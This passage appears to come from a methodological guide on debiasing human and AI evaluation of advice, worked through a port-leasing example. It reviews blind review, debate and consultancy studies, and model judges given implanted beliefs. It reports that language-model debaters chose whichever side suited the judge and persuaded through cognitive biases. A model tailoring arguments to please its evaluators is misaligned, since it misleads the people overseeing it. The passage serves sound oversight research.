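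Better belief questions would not prevent this, because they don't measure what raters know. The evaluator can give raters a short port finance test with known answers, then add each rater's result to the regression and let it affect the ratings of F and G separately. He also needs some specialists who oppose leasing and some supporters who aren't specialists. If specialists in both camps rate F higher than non-specialists with the same stance, their knowledge probably explains the difference. He can then predict the score a neutral rater with a specialist's knowledge would give, which in this example is 6.4.

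If every specialist favours leasing, the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether they reflect expertise or agreement. He can ask the specialists to write down why the technical argument is sound and have a port economist from outside the city check their reasons. Until then, he should report both 6.0, the result of full adjustment, and 7.0, the specialists' own average, since F's quality could lie anywhere between them.

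## Hiding the conclusion from the evaluator

Balancing the pool and adjusting the scores are both meant to cancel the prior-agreement effect after it occurs. An evaluator can instead try to prevent it with a *conclusion-blind evaluation*, in which raters score a memo's evidence and reasoning without seeing what it recommends. This suits scores meant to measure the quality of the reasoning. Most of the evidence on this method comes from manuscript review at academic journals, so how far it applies to AI advice is partly a matter of judgment.

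Milder measures, such as telling evaluators to ignore the conclusion, don't seem to be enough. Edwards and Smith's students could not ignore it when told to, and reviewers may not notice its influence. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Atkinson and colleagues in which reviewers were about a third as likely to reject a manuscript if its results were statistically significant. Reviewers who rejected the other versions often attributed their decision to the study's design, although every version had the same design.

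Breaking the score into separate criteria doesn't solve the problem either. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reports how authors scored the reviews of their own papers. They scored reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than reviews recommending rejection, and roughly a point higher on five-point scales for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness.

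### Reversing the finding

An evaluator can measure how much a conclusion affects ratings by showing different raters versions of the same work with opposite conclusions. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 referees a report of a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. The referees all reviewed for a behaviourist journal, and behaviourists generally denied that rewards have this effect. One group read results that supported the behaviourist view. For a second group, Mahoney swapped two of the three curves, so that the same figures contradicted that view. A third group saw only the introduction and methods. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

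| What referees saw | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradicting their view | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The methods sections were identical, but referees rated them 1.8 points higher when they liked the results. If all the referees were firm behaviourists, the agreement slope λ is half that gap, or 0.9, which corresponds to about 1.35 on a ten-point scale. This estimate is rough because there were only 67 completed reviews across five groups. The last two groups read ambiguous results and usually recommended rejection, whichever way the discussion interpreted the data. Raters who see the conclusion may therefore also mark down an honest memo that finds the evidence evenly balanced.

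A larger trial examined a related bias, the preference for positive findings. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes how Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, they also gave its methods a higher score (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of its errors (0.41 against 0.85). A positive finding need not match what each reviewer believed beforehand, so this bias differs from a preference for confirming evidence.

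Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Metascience on Peer Review* reports a field experiment that varied a study's originality and statistical significance. Earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects, according to a Discover article about the experiment. Augusteijn and colleagues asked 687 academics and 113 students to rate an abstract about test anxiety. Academics who judged it as a journal article gave it 3.55 out of 7 on average when the main result was significant and 3.54 when it wasn't. They read only an abstract, and probably few of them cared whether its hypothesis was true. Behaviourists reading an attack on behaviourism had more at stake, as would councillors who have campaigned for a port lease.

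For the port, the evaluator prepares a mirror image of each memo by swapping the figures for the two options. If memo G projects a yearly income of $12 million under public management and $10 million under a lease, its mirror image projects $10 million under public management and $12 million under a lease, and recommends leasing. Each rater sees one randomly chosen version of each memo, and the evaluator records the score and the version. The averages below are for the pool with 80% supporters and λ at 1.

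| Analysis | Version for leasing | Version against leasing | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| G | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The means equal the true scores even though the raters are unevenly split and the evaluator hasn't measured their prior beliefs. The method would work even if every rater supported leasing, or if opponents reacted more strongly than supporters. It requires only that each rater's bonus for a welcome memo equal his penalty for an unwelcome one.

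This method is limited because few real memos have a true mirror image. The evaluator can swap two income projections, but not a passage about the operator's broken contract in another city, which has no counterpart under public management. Some raters may also know that terminals like this one usually earn more under a lease, which gives them a sound reason to doubt one version's figures. Mirroring only the income projection is more practical. The gap between the versions gives an estimate of λ, which can then be used to adjust the scores of the unaltered memos. This assumes that the slope is the same for the rest of the memo.

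Mirrored memos also contain false figures, so the evaluator must keep the memos away from anyone deciding about the port and tell raters about the false figures afterwards. When Mahoney explained his experiment to the referees, 13 of the 57 who returned a questionnaire objected, mainly to the deception.

### Removing the recommendation

Mahoney suggested that journals could ask referees to judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results. His third group did this and rated the methods 3.4 on average, close to 3.3, the midpoint of the other two groups' ratings. This would be expected if hiding the results removed the bias, but the differences between the third group and the others were not statistically significant.

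The blind referees rated the study's contribution slightly higher than even the referees who had read welcome results did, perhaps because they assumed that the missing parts would be good. An evaluator should therefore not compare blind scores for one adviser with open scores for another.

To apply this to the port, the evaluator first sorts each memo's contents into factual claims, forecasts, inferences and value weights. Deleting the final recommendation is rarely enough, because he can usually work it out from the inferences. He can instead call the options A and B, choosing at random which one is the lease. For memo G, the result might look like this.

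| Part | Original memo | What the rater sees | What the rater scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | The terminal earned $11 million last year | The same | Whether the accounts support it |
| Forecast | Traffic will grow by 3% a year | The same | Whether the method and range are reasonable |
| Inference | Public management will therefore earn more than the lease | Option B will therefore earn more than option A | Whether it follows from the facts and forecasts |
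| Value weight | Protecting jobs matters more than a guaranteed income | The same, on a separate page | Whether it matches the council's stated goals |
| Recommendation | Do not lease | Nothing | Nothing |

The value weights can reveal the recommendation, so they go on a separate page, and a different group of raters should score them. Someone who won't be scoring the memos should do the redaction, and a second person should check that every step of the argument is still there. With thousands of memos, a language model could do the redaction, with people checking a sample.

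Political scientists have tried something similar with real manuscripts. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* for which authors submitted either a study plan or a finished paper without its results. The editors received 19 submissions, sent ten to reviewers and accepted three, all before anyone involved in the decisions had seen a result. Reviewers declined 37% of requests, compared with the journal's usual 47%.

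The editors, Findley and colleagues, thought that reviewers who did not see the results paid more attention than usual to theory and to how well the design tested it. Reviewers of fieldwork also asked for more detail about the country under study. This is encouraging for applying the method to AI advice, where raters should examine the link between the evidence and the conclusion. But the editors had no comparison group that reviewed the same papers with results, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from hiding the results.

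Their reviewers also repeatedly asked whether a study with missing results would still be worth publishing if it had found nothing, and for many of the rejected papers they decided it would not. One of Mahoney's blind referees wrote that only one outcome would merit publication. A rater of the port memo could likewise decide that its analysis is sound only if option B turns out to be the lease. The evaluator can ask raters to write down such conditions, since these show where a prior is still affecting the score.

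Findley and colleagues received no qualitative case studies, and one explanation they offer is that nobody can describe such research without its findings. The researcher develops the argument while studying the case, so removing the findings removes the argument. A port memo that compares two income projections can still make sense after redaction, but one that tells the history of a similar lease in another city may not. If it doesn't, raters will blame the reasoning for gaps that the redaction created.

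Hiding conclusions doesn't make raters agree. Mahoney's referees expected their ratings of the methods to correlate at 0.69, but the actual correlation was 0.03. He also warned that training referees to agree might only give them the same biases. A blind evaluation therefore still needs many raters, and it doesn't correct any prejudice they share about methods, such as distrust of traffic forecasts.

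### Releasing the memo in stages

If raters must eventually judge the complete memo, the evaluator can show it to them in parts. Raters first score the facts and forecasts, then the reasoning that compares the disguised options, and finally the full memo with its recommendation. They lock each score before seeing the next part. If the recommendation changes their minds about an earlier score, they give a new score and a reason, and the evaluator keeps both scores.

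*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a two-stage form of peer review for the journal *BMC Psychology*. Reviewers first judged the rationale and methods without seeing the results, and the editors decided whether to accept the paper in principle. If they accepted it, the reviewers then read the full paper. The journal could reverse an acceptance only if the results or discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without justification.

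BMC Psychology's pilot showed that a journal can run results-blind peer review, but not that it reduces bias. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, gives interim figures showing that authors opted in for 14 of the first 50 submissions (28%). Six of these papers had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days compared with 82 for the journal's standard submissions. Because authors volunteered and every participating paper went through blind review, there was no fair comparison. The pilot ran from 2016 to 2020, and the journal has since returned to reviewing only complete manuscripts.

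In forensic science, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues have proposed a similar procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner analyses and documents the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and the procedure limits how the examiner can revise that analysis afterwards. Otherwise the suspect's print might influence which features the examiner notices in a blurred mark. Similarly, in the first stages of a port evaluation, raters commit to a view of the evidence before they see the recommendation. The comparison is weaker at the last stage because the recommendation is part of the advice the port raters are judging, whereas a suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two prints match.

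Staging also shows how each rater responds to the recommendation. Suppose memo F's evidence supports a ten-year lease, but the memo recommends forty years. Both camps lock a score of 6.0 before the recommendation appears. Supporters then raise their score to 6.5 and opponents lower theirs to 4.5. The average change, weighting the camps equally, is −0.5, which is a reasonable penalty for going beyond the evidence. Half the difference between the two changes is

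(0.5 − (−1.5)) / 2 = 1.0

which is the agreement slope. Separating the two effects in this way assumes equal slopes in both camps. Raters may also stay close to their locked scores to appear consistent, which would make the slope look flatter than it is.

Physicists use a related method, *blind analysis*, to keep their expectations from influencing their results. Software adds an undisclosed number to the result or conceals which data belong to which condition. The researchers settle their methods and look for errors before they learn what was hidden. In 2015, MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended this method to other sciences because people tend to stop looking for errors once a result looks right.

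For the port, blind analysis mainly protects against the evaluator's own bias. He may also have a view on leasing, which could influence which inconsistent raters he excludes and which regression he reports. A colleague can relabel the memos at random before he sees any scores and reveal the original labels only after he has finalized the analysis.

### Checking whether raters guessed the recommendation

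Redaction only works if raters can't tell what the memo recommends. After raters lock their scores for the reasoning, the evaluator asks each one whether the memo favours or opposes leasing, with "don't know" as an option, and how confident he is. Suppose 75 of 100 raters guess correctly when chance would give 50. The standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

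Bang and colleagues proposed a standard measure for clinical trials in 2004:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

The index is 0 when raters guess no better than chance and 1 when all of them guess correctly. With 75 correct guesses and 25 wrong ones, it is (75 − 25) / 100 = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.67. Raters who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. If 45 raters guess correctly, 15 guess wrong and 40 don't know, the index is 0.30, even though three-quarters of those who guessed were right.

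Suppose that hiding the conclusion only partly works, that raters respond to a guessed recommendation as strongly as they would to a printed one, and that both camps guess equally well. The usual tilt is then multiplied by the index, which gives the following averages in the 80 to 20 pool.

| Raters guessing correctly | Blinding index | Memo F | Memo G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
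| 65% | 0.30 | 6.18 | 6.32 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 6.30 | 6.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 6.60 | 5.90 |

If 75% of raters guess correctly, memo F still scores higher than memo G, though F is worse. G scores higher only when fewer than about 71% guess correctly. The true tilt is probably smaller, because a rater who is unsure of his guess has less reason to act on it. If every rater were only 70% confident and the tilt shrank in proportion, it would be 40% as large (2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4), and F would average 6.12 and G 6.38.

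The evaluator should calculate the index separately for each memo. Suppose each rater assumes that a sensible memo agrees with him. In the 80 to 20 pool, 80% then guess "lease" for both memos, so the index is 0.60 for F and −0.60 for G. The average is zero because the raters can't tell the memos apart. They score both memos too high because each thinks he is reading advice he agrees with, but the increase is the same for both, so G keeps its lead.

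A rater may also guess a memo's conclusion from his own score, assuming that a memo he liked must have agreed with him. To avoid this, whoever runs the evaluation can ask a separate group to read the redacted memos and guess their conclusions without scoring them.

He should also ask raters what revealed the recommendation. *Effectiveness of physiotherapy exercise following hip arthroplasty for osteoarthritis*, a review of physiotherapy trials, concealed several details of each paper from one assessor and checked each kind of detail separately. Masking succeeded for 100% of author affiliations and 83% of authors, but only 33% of journals. If most port raters mention a forty-year contract term, the evaluator can move that detail to a separate question and test the memo again. A counterbalanced pool is a second safeguard if the redaction fails.

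Some memos present only one side's evidence, so raters will still be able to guess which side they favor. Raters should mark these memos down for being one-sided, but the evaluator can't hide their direction without adding the missing evidence, which would improve them. If most raters support leasing, a one-sided memo for leasing will therefore get a larger bonus from their agreement than a careful memo whose direction is harder to guess.

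### What raters lose

An implausible conclusion can be a sign of a mistake or fraud. Findley and colleagues discuss a 2014 paper by LaCour and Green which claimed that canvassing had large and lasting effects on support for gay marriage. The journal retracted it over alleged fraud, including in the data collection. Findley and colleagues suggest that reviewers who hadn't seen the results might have examined the design and data collection more closely. But those reviewers would also have missed a warning sign, because the reported effect was far out of line with nearly all earlier research on persuasion. Port raters should therefore see the size of each forecast, even if they don't know which option it favours, so that they can question an income three times that of any comparable terminal.

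Sound reasoning can also precede a poor recommendation. A memo might contain a good analysis of rents and traffic but recommend a lease on terms the analysis didn't cover. If developers trained an adviser only on blind scores, the training wouldn't reward it for making recommendations that follow from its analysis. This is a good reason to include the final stage, in which raters judge whether the recommendation follows, and to report that judgment separately from the locked score.

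Blind raters may also find fewer mistakes than hostile ones. Mahoney's manuscript accidentally contradicted itself about the number of children in the experiment. Of the referees who disliked the results, 71% noticed the contradiction, compared with 25% of those who liked them and 36% of those who saw no results. If these rates held for the port and raters worked independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of a hostile and a friendly reader would catch such an error, compared with 59% for two blind readers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the blind referees, because the results section contained a second clue that they never saw. Even so, the evaluator should not rely on blind raters to find errors. He can use their scores for reasoning and have a few known opponents of the recommendation check the complete memo for mistakes.

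## Showing evaluators the case for both sides

An evaluator can show every rater the best case against a memo's recommendation instead of hiding the recommendation. An opponent can point out mistakes that sympathetic readers miss, such as the contradiction in Mahoney's manuscript.

Most of the evidence on this approach comes from research on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an assigned answer, typically the wrong one half the time, and the judge asks it questions. A rater who reads a single memo about the port is in much the same position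 as a consultancy judge.

### Why an opposing case might help

Edwards and Smith's experiment suggested that readers rarely look for flaws in an argument they welcome. In a debate, the opponent supplies the objections they miss. But reading evidence on both sides hardened opinions in the 1979 death penalty experiment, so showing raters both cases could also strengthen their existing beliefs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four difficult two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time, and half of them first read two short AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Those who had read both arguments deferred less to the model they questioned. On average, talking to it multiplied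 the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others.

Showing evaluators both sides made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth on average. Seeing an opposing case made evaluators less influenced by the model's answer, but that answer was often right.

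### Separating corrections from new mistakes

A stronger test records each judge's answer, shows the exchange and then asks again. The change in accuracy is

share who moved from wrong to right − share who moved from right to wrong

so the experimenter should report both shares. A protocol that corrects many people and misleads just as many would otherwise look as if it had no effect.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used this design with people with strong beliefs. They chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics from 650 candidates. Each participant judged several factual claims as true or false, before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources the researchers supplied. The results below come from 448 debate sessions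 and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among skeptics. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

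Debate did better than consultancy with mainstream judges almost entirely because it led them to abandon fewer right answers. The published percentages imply that these judges corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers after debate and about 42% after consultancy. But they abandoned 36% of their right answers after consultancy and only 13% after debate. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence also rose twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

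Firm beliefs remained hard to correct. After a debate, judges abandoned 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence.

Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant had argued for the judge's first answer. Judges' accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.3% when the consultant argued for that answer and fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when it argued against it. The influence of judges' prior beliefs is easier to see in how often they ended up with the consultant's answer.

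| Consultant argued | Judges who ended up with its answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| Against the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% |

A consultant who was right gained 15 points from agreeing with the judge's first answer, and one who was wrong gained 30. Some of this effect may only reflect judges' reluctance to change an answer they had already given. The judges also chose their own first answers, so the claims in the two rows may have differed in difficulty.

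### Weaker beliefs about unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics on which most people have only vague beliefs, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion. Their 507 participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that scientists had or had not achieved controlled fusion. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, and chose again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each participant saw only one exchange, whereas each of Rahman's 68 participants judged several.

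Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same specific question again. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. As in the COVID-19 study, consultancy changed many minds in both directions. It corrected 41% of wrong answers and overturned 44% of right ones, compared with 35% and 11% for debate. Average confidence, on a 100-point scale, rose by 16 points after consultancy and by 10 after debate.

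The consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a difference of 19 points between the two gains, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 36. Debate probably did better, but how much better is unclear from this study.

The results for people with true and false general beliefs show how much influence the prior kept.

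| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Gap | 41.7 points | 25.8 points | 22.9 points | 23.9 points |

Debate reduced the gap by nearly two-fifths, while consultancy left it about the same. Each debate group had fewer than 50 people, so the reduction could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people who started with a false general belief were right less than half the time.

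In a separate condition, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was close to the other debate group's result but not significantly better than guessing. Whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions remains uncertain.

### Language-model judges

Language models could already answer many of the questions, so Carro and colleagues added a true or false general belief to the model's instructions. The table shows accuracy on the specific statements before and after a debate.

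| Judge | True belief implanted | False belief implanted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given, much like the camps in the death penalty experiment. Claude's shifts were small enough to be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all seven panel experiments that Carro and colleagues ran. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its given belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, as if it deferred to whoever was arguing.

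Each judge had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some judges may have followed the first part more closely, which wouldn't show how a model treats a belief it acquired in training. Without implanted beliefs, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that narrowly missed significance.

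Three small open-source models did worse, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma-3-4B, with no implanted belief, was right 68% of the time when the correct side went first and 27% when it went second. An evaluator who uses a language-model judge should therefore present every debate in both orders.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped human judges who had read the same debate into panels of three and took a majority vote. Panel accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

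p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which turns 60% into 65%, but 40% into 35%. Membership therefore still mattered. After the debate, panels in which most members had started with a true general belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for panels in which most had started with a false one. Adding members doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% during a moderated chat, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person deliberated with two language models, their accuracy rose by about three points, which could easily be due to chance.

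Language models on a panel were more likely to change their answers when they were in the minority. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave two of them one belief and the third the opposite, and let them discuss the debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and panel accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Without the consensus requirement, lone judges with a true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time and lone judges with a false belief adopted one 18% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance.

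Mixed panels, with judges drawn from five models and given varied demographic profiles, did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven. In panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though not significantly. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to adopt a right answer than to abandon one. Carro and colleagues can't say whether the mix of models or the profiles made the difference. The implanted false beliefs also took hold less firmly in these panels, which may have left more judges able to argue for the truth. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

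For evaluating AI advice, this favours collecting independent scores from people on both sides and averaging them before any discussion. Neither study tested structured joint work between opposed evaluators, which differs from free discussion.

### Why the results differ

The human results mostly agree, but the language-model results conflict. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic traits and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. It reached 77.3% after debate, or 78.5% if the debaters knew its profile, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro's judges with implanted beliefs mostly stayed close to 50%.

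One likely reason is that the judges differed in how much they still had to learn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat consultancy when debaters quote from a text the judge can't see, and that other researchers found smaller gains in areas such as mathematics and coding. Rahman's debaters had source documents, while Carro's language-model judges probably knew the facts already and gave wrong answers because of their instructions, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro's implanted beliefs may also have been stronger than the profiles in Rahman's study.

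Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than most people would use. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. This may explain why Recchia and colleagues, whose model was right on three-quarters of the questions, found no overall benefit from showing both arguments. Debate is most valuable when the adviser is unreliable or when nobody knows how reliable it is, as with the port.

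### What transfers to the port

Both studies needed questions with known answers to tell corrections from new mistakes. If supporters and opponents of leasing move closer together after a debate, the evaluator can't tell whether they have become more accurate or one debater was more persuasive.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no accepted answers. When language models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge described to them, even when it conflicted with their own earlier answers. They were also more persuasive when arguing for positions they had previously endorsed, and when debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. The port evaluator should therefore assign the sides, have both debaters write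 each round at the same time, and not assume that the winner's recommendation is the better option.

Rewarding debaters for winning carries a further risk. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that arguments appealing to cognitive biases still sway judges in debates.

The evidence applies best to the factual claims in a memo, such as whether the operator broke its contract in another city. A debater can settle such a claim by producing a document, much as Rahman's debaters cited sources. The evidence applies less well to a traffic forecast for the next 40 years, and hardly at all to how to weigh dockworkers' jobs against rent.

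The evaluator can still measure whether an opposing case reduces the agreement slope λ. He has the same system write a rebuttal of equal length to each memo. On each side, a random half of the raters see the memo alone, and the other half see it with the rebuttal. All of them score only the memo. If the rebuttal reduces λ, the gap between supporters' and opponents' scores will be smaller among the raters who saw it.

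If rebuttals shrank evaluators' preference for matching advice by the same proportion as the gap shrank in Carro's human debates, λ would fall from 1 to about 0.62. Memo F would then average 6.37 and memo G 6.13 in the pool with 80% supporters, so the worse memo would still score higher. With an effect this size, rebuttals would be a useful addition to a balanced pool or a statistical adjustment but couldn't replace either.

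The rebuttals also have to be equally good. A strong attack on G and a weak one on F would lower G's scores from raters on both sides, and balancing the raters would not correct that. To test this, the evaluator can check whether both rebuttals catch the same planted error.

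## Having evaluators who disagree reach a joint assessment

In the port example, supporters of leasing give memo G 5.5 and opponents give it 7.5. Averaging the two scores doesn't explain the gap between them. Supporters may have found a real mistake, misread a passage, or used criteria that opponents don't share. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree accept rules in advance, work together to find out why they disagree, and publish the results jointly.

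Open discussion can also reveal why evaluators disagree, but those in the minority may give way just to fit in, as some of the language-model judges on Carro's panels seemed to do. An adversarial collaboration guards against this by having each side score alone first and by not requiring agreement at the end.

### The procedure

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) proposed rules for joint projects between scientists who disagree. A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust coordinates the work and settles disputes about procedure. An evaluator could adapt the rules to AI advice as follows.

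1. Each side writes down which option it favours and how likely it thinks that option is to be better.
2. Before anyone reads a memo, both sides agree on the scoring criteria and on what evidence would change their minds. They also write down how they would interpret results they don't expect.
3. The arbiter keeps this agreement, so that nobody can later misremember it.
4. Each side scores the memos alone and gives a reason for every deduction.
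5. Each side restates the other's case until the other side accepts the restatement as fair. Anyone who then changes a score gives a reason, and the arbiter keeps both scores.
6. The two sides choose how to check the factual points on which they differ. After seeing the results, each side may ask for one more check.
7. They publish a joint report with the agreed findings, both sets of scores and a short statement from each side on what remains in dispute.

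The arbiter also controls the data and sets deadlines. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other side and explain what happened. This prevents either side from suppressing results it dislikes.

### Separating facts from values in the port scores

Suppose two supporters and two opponents of leasing follow this procedure for memo G. The memo forecasts that traffic will grow by 3% a year, which would bring in $12 million a year under public management, compared with $10 million under a lease. It also gives heavy weight to public control, the city's power to set fees and decide who works at the terminal. Most of the gap between the two sides comes from these two points, according to the evaluators' written reasons. The supporters expect growth of only 1% and think the memo overrates public control.

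The arbiter asks both sides what observation would settle each disagreement. For the forecast, they agree to test the memo's method on past traffic. An outside economist applies the method to data available ten years ago and compares the predictions with the traffic since then. If the method overestimated growth by about one percentage point a year, both sides might accept 2% as the best available figure and rescore the memo.

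Two people could agree about every consequence of the lease and still disagree about how much public control is worth, so no observation would settle that question. The arbiter therefore asks for another score that leaves it out.

| What both sides assume | Supporters' score for G | Opponents' score for G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the memo | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic grows by 2% a year | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
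| Traffic grows by 2%, and public control doesn't count | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The forecast accounts for 1.0 of the original 2.0 points and public control for 0.8. The remaining 0.2 may be due to chance or to a difference nobody has identified.

This split can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose wages and repair costs would rise faster than fees if growth slowed, reducing the terminal's income under public management to $9.5 million at 2% growth and $7 million at 1%. Keeping control would then cost the city $0.5 million a year at 2% growth but $3 million at 1%. Supporters who still expect 1% may object more strongly to the weight on control, so removing that weight first could make the disagreement over values look larger. One person on each side can go through the steps in reverse order to check.

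The council learns from the joint report that memo G's forecast is probably too high. With the corrected figure, the recommendation holds only if keeping control is worth at least $0.5 million a year, which is for the elected councillors to judge rather than the raters.

Some factual disagreements can't be settled either, such as how much the terminal would earn under the option the city rejects. The economist's test shows only how reliable the forecasting method has been. The report should list these disagreements separately from those over values, since better evidence could still narrow the factual ones.

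The pool still needs to be balanced after the forecast is corrected. Suppose memo F relies on a forecast of 1% growth, and the check moves its scores from 7.0 and 5.0 to 6.5 and 5.5. The agreement slope λ is now 0.5 for both memos. If all the raters in the 80 to 20 pool received the economist's findings and responded the same way, F would average 6.3 and G 6.2, so the worse memo would still score higher.

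### What scientists have learned from it

Mellers and her co-authors developed their rules while studying a well-known error. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Some estimated how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and others estimated how many were feminist bank tellers. The second group tended to give higher numbers, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

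Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Hertwig thought some people read "and" as adding two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "and are", which he predicted would make the error disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. The two men designed three experiments together, and Mellers collected the data as arbiter. The table shows the average estimates.

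| Other categories each participant estimated | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The error disappeared only when participants had no other category to estimate, which none of the three researchers had anticipated. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about the explanation and wrote separate discussions. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. According to FORRT, they found the error for Linda, with no support for Hertwig's explanation, but did not find it for a second character, James.

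The collaboration showed that a detail of the materials changed the result, though it did not settle the dispute. An evaluator might similarly find, for example, that supporters and opponents differ more when they score memos side by side than when they score each one alone.

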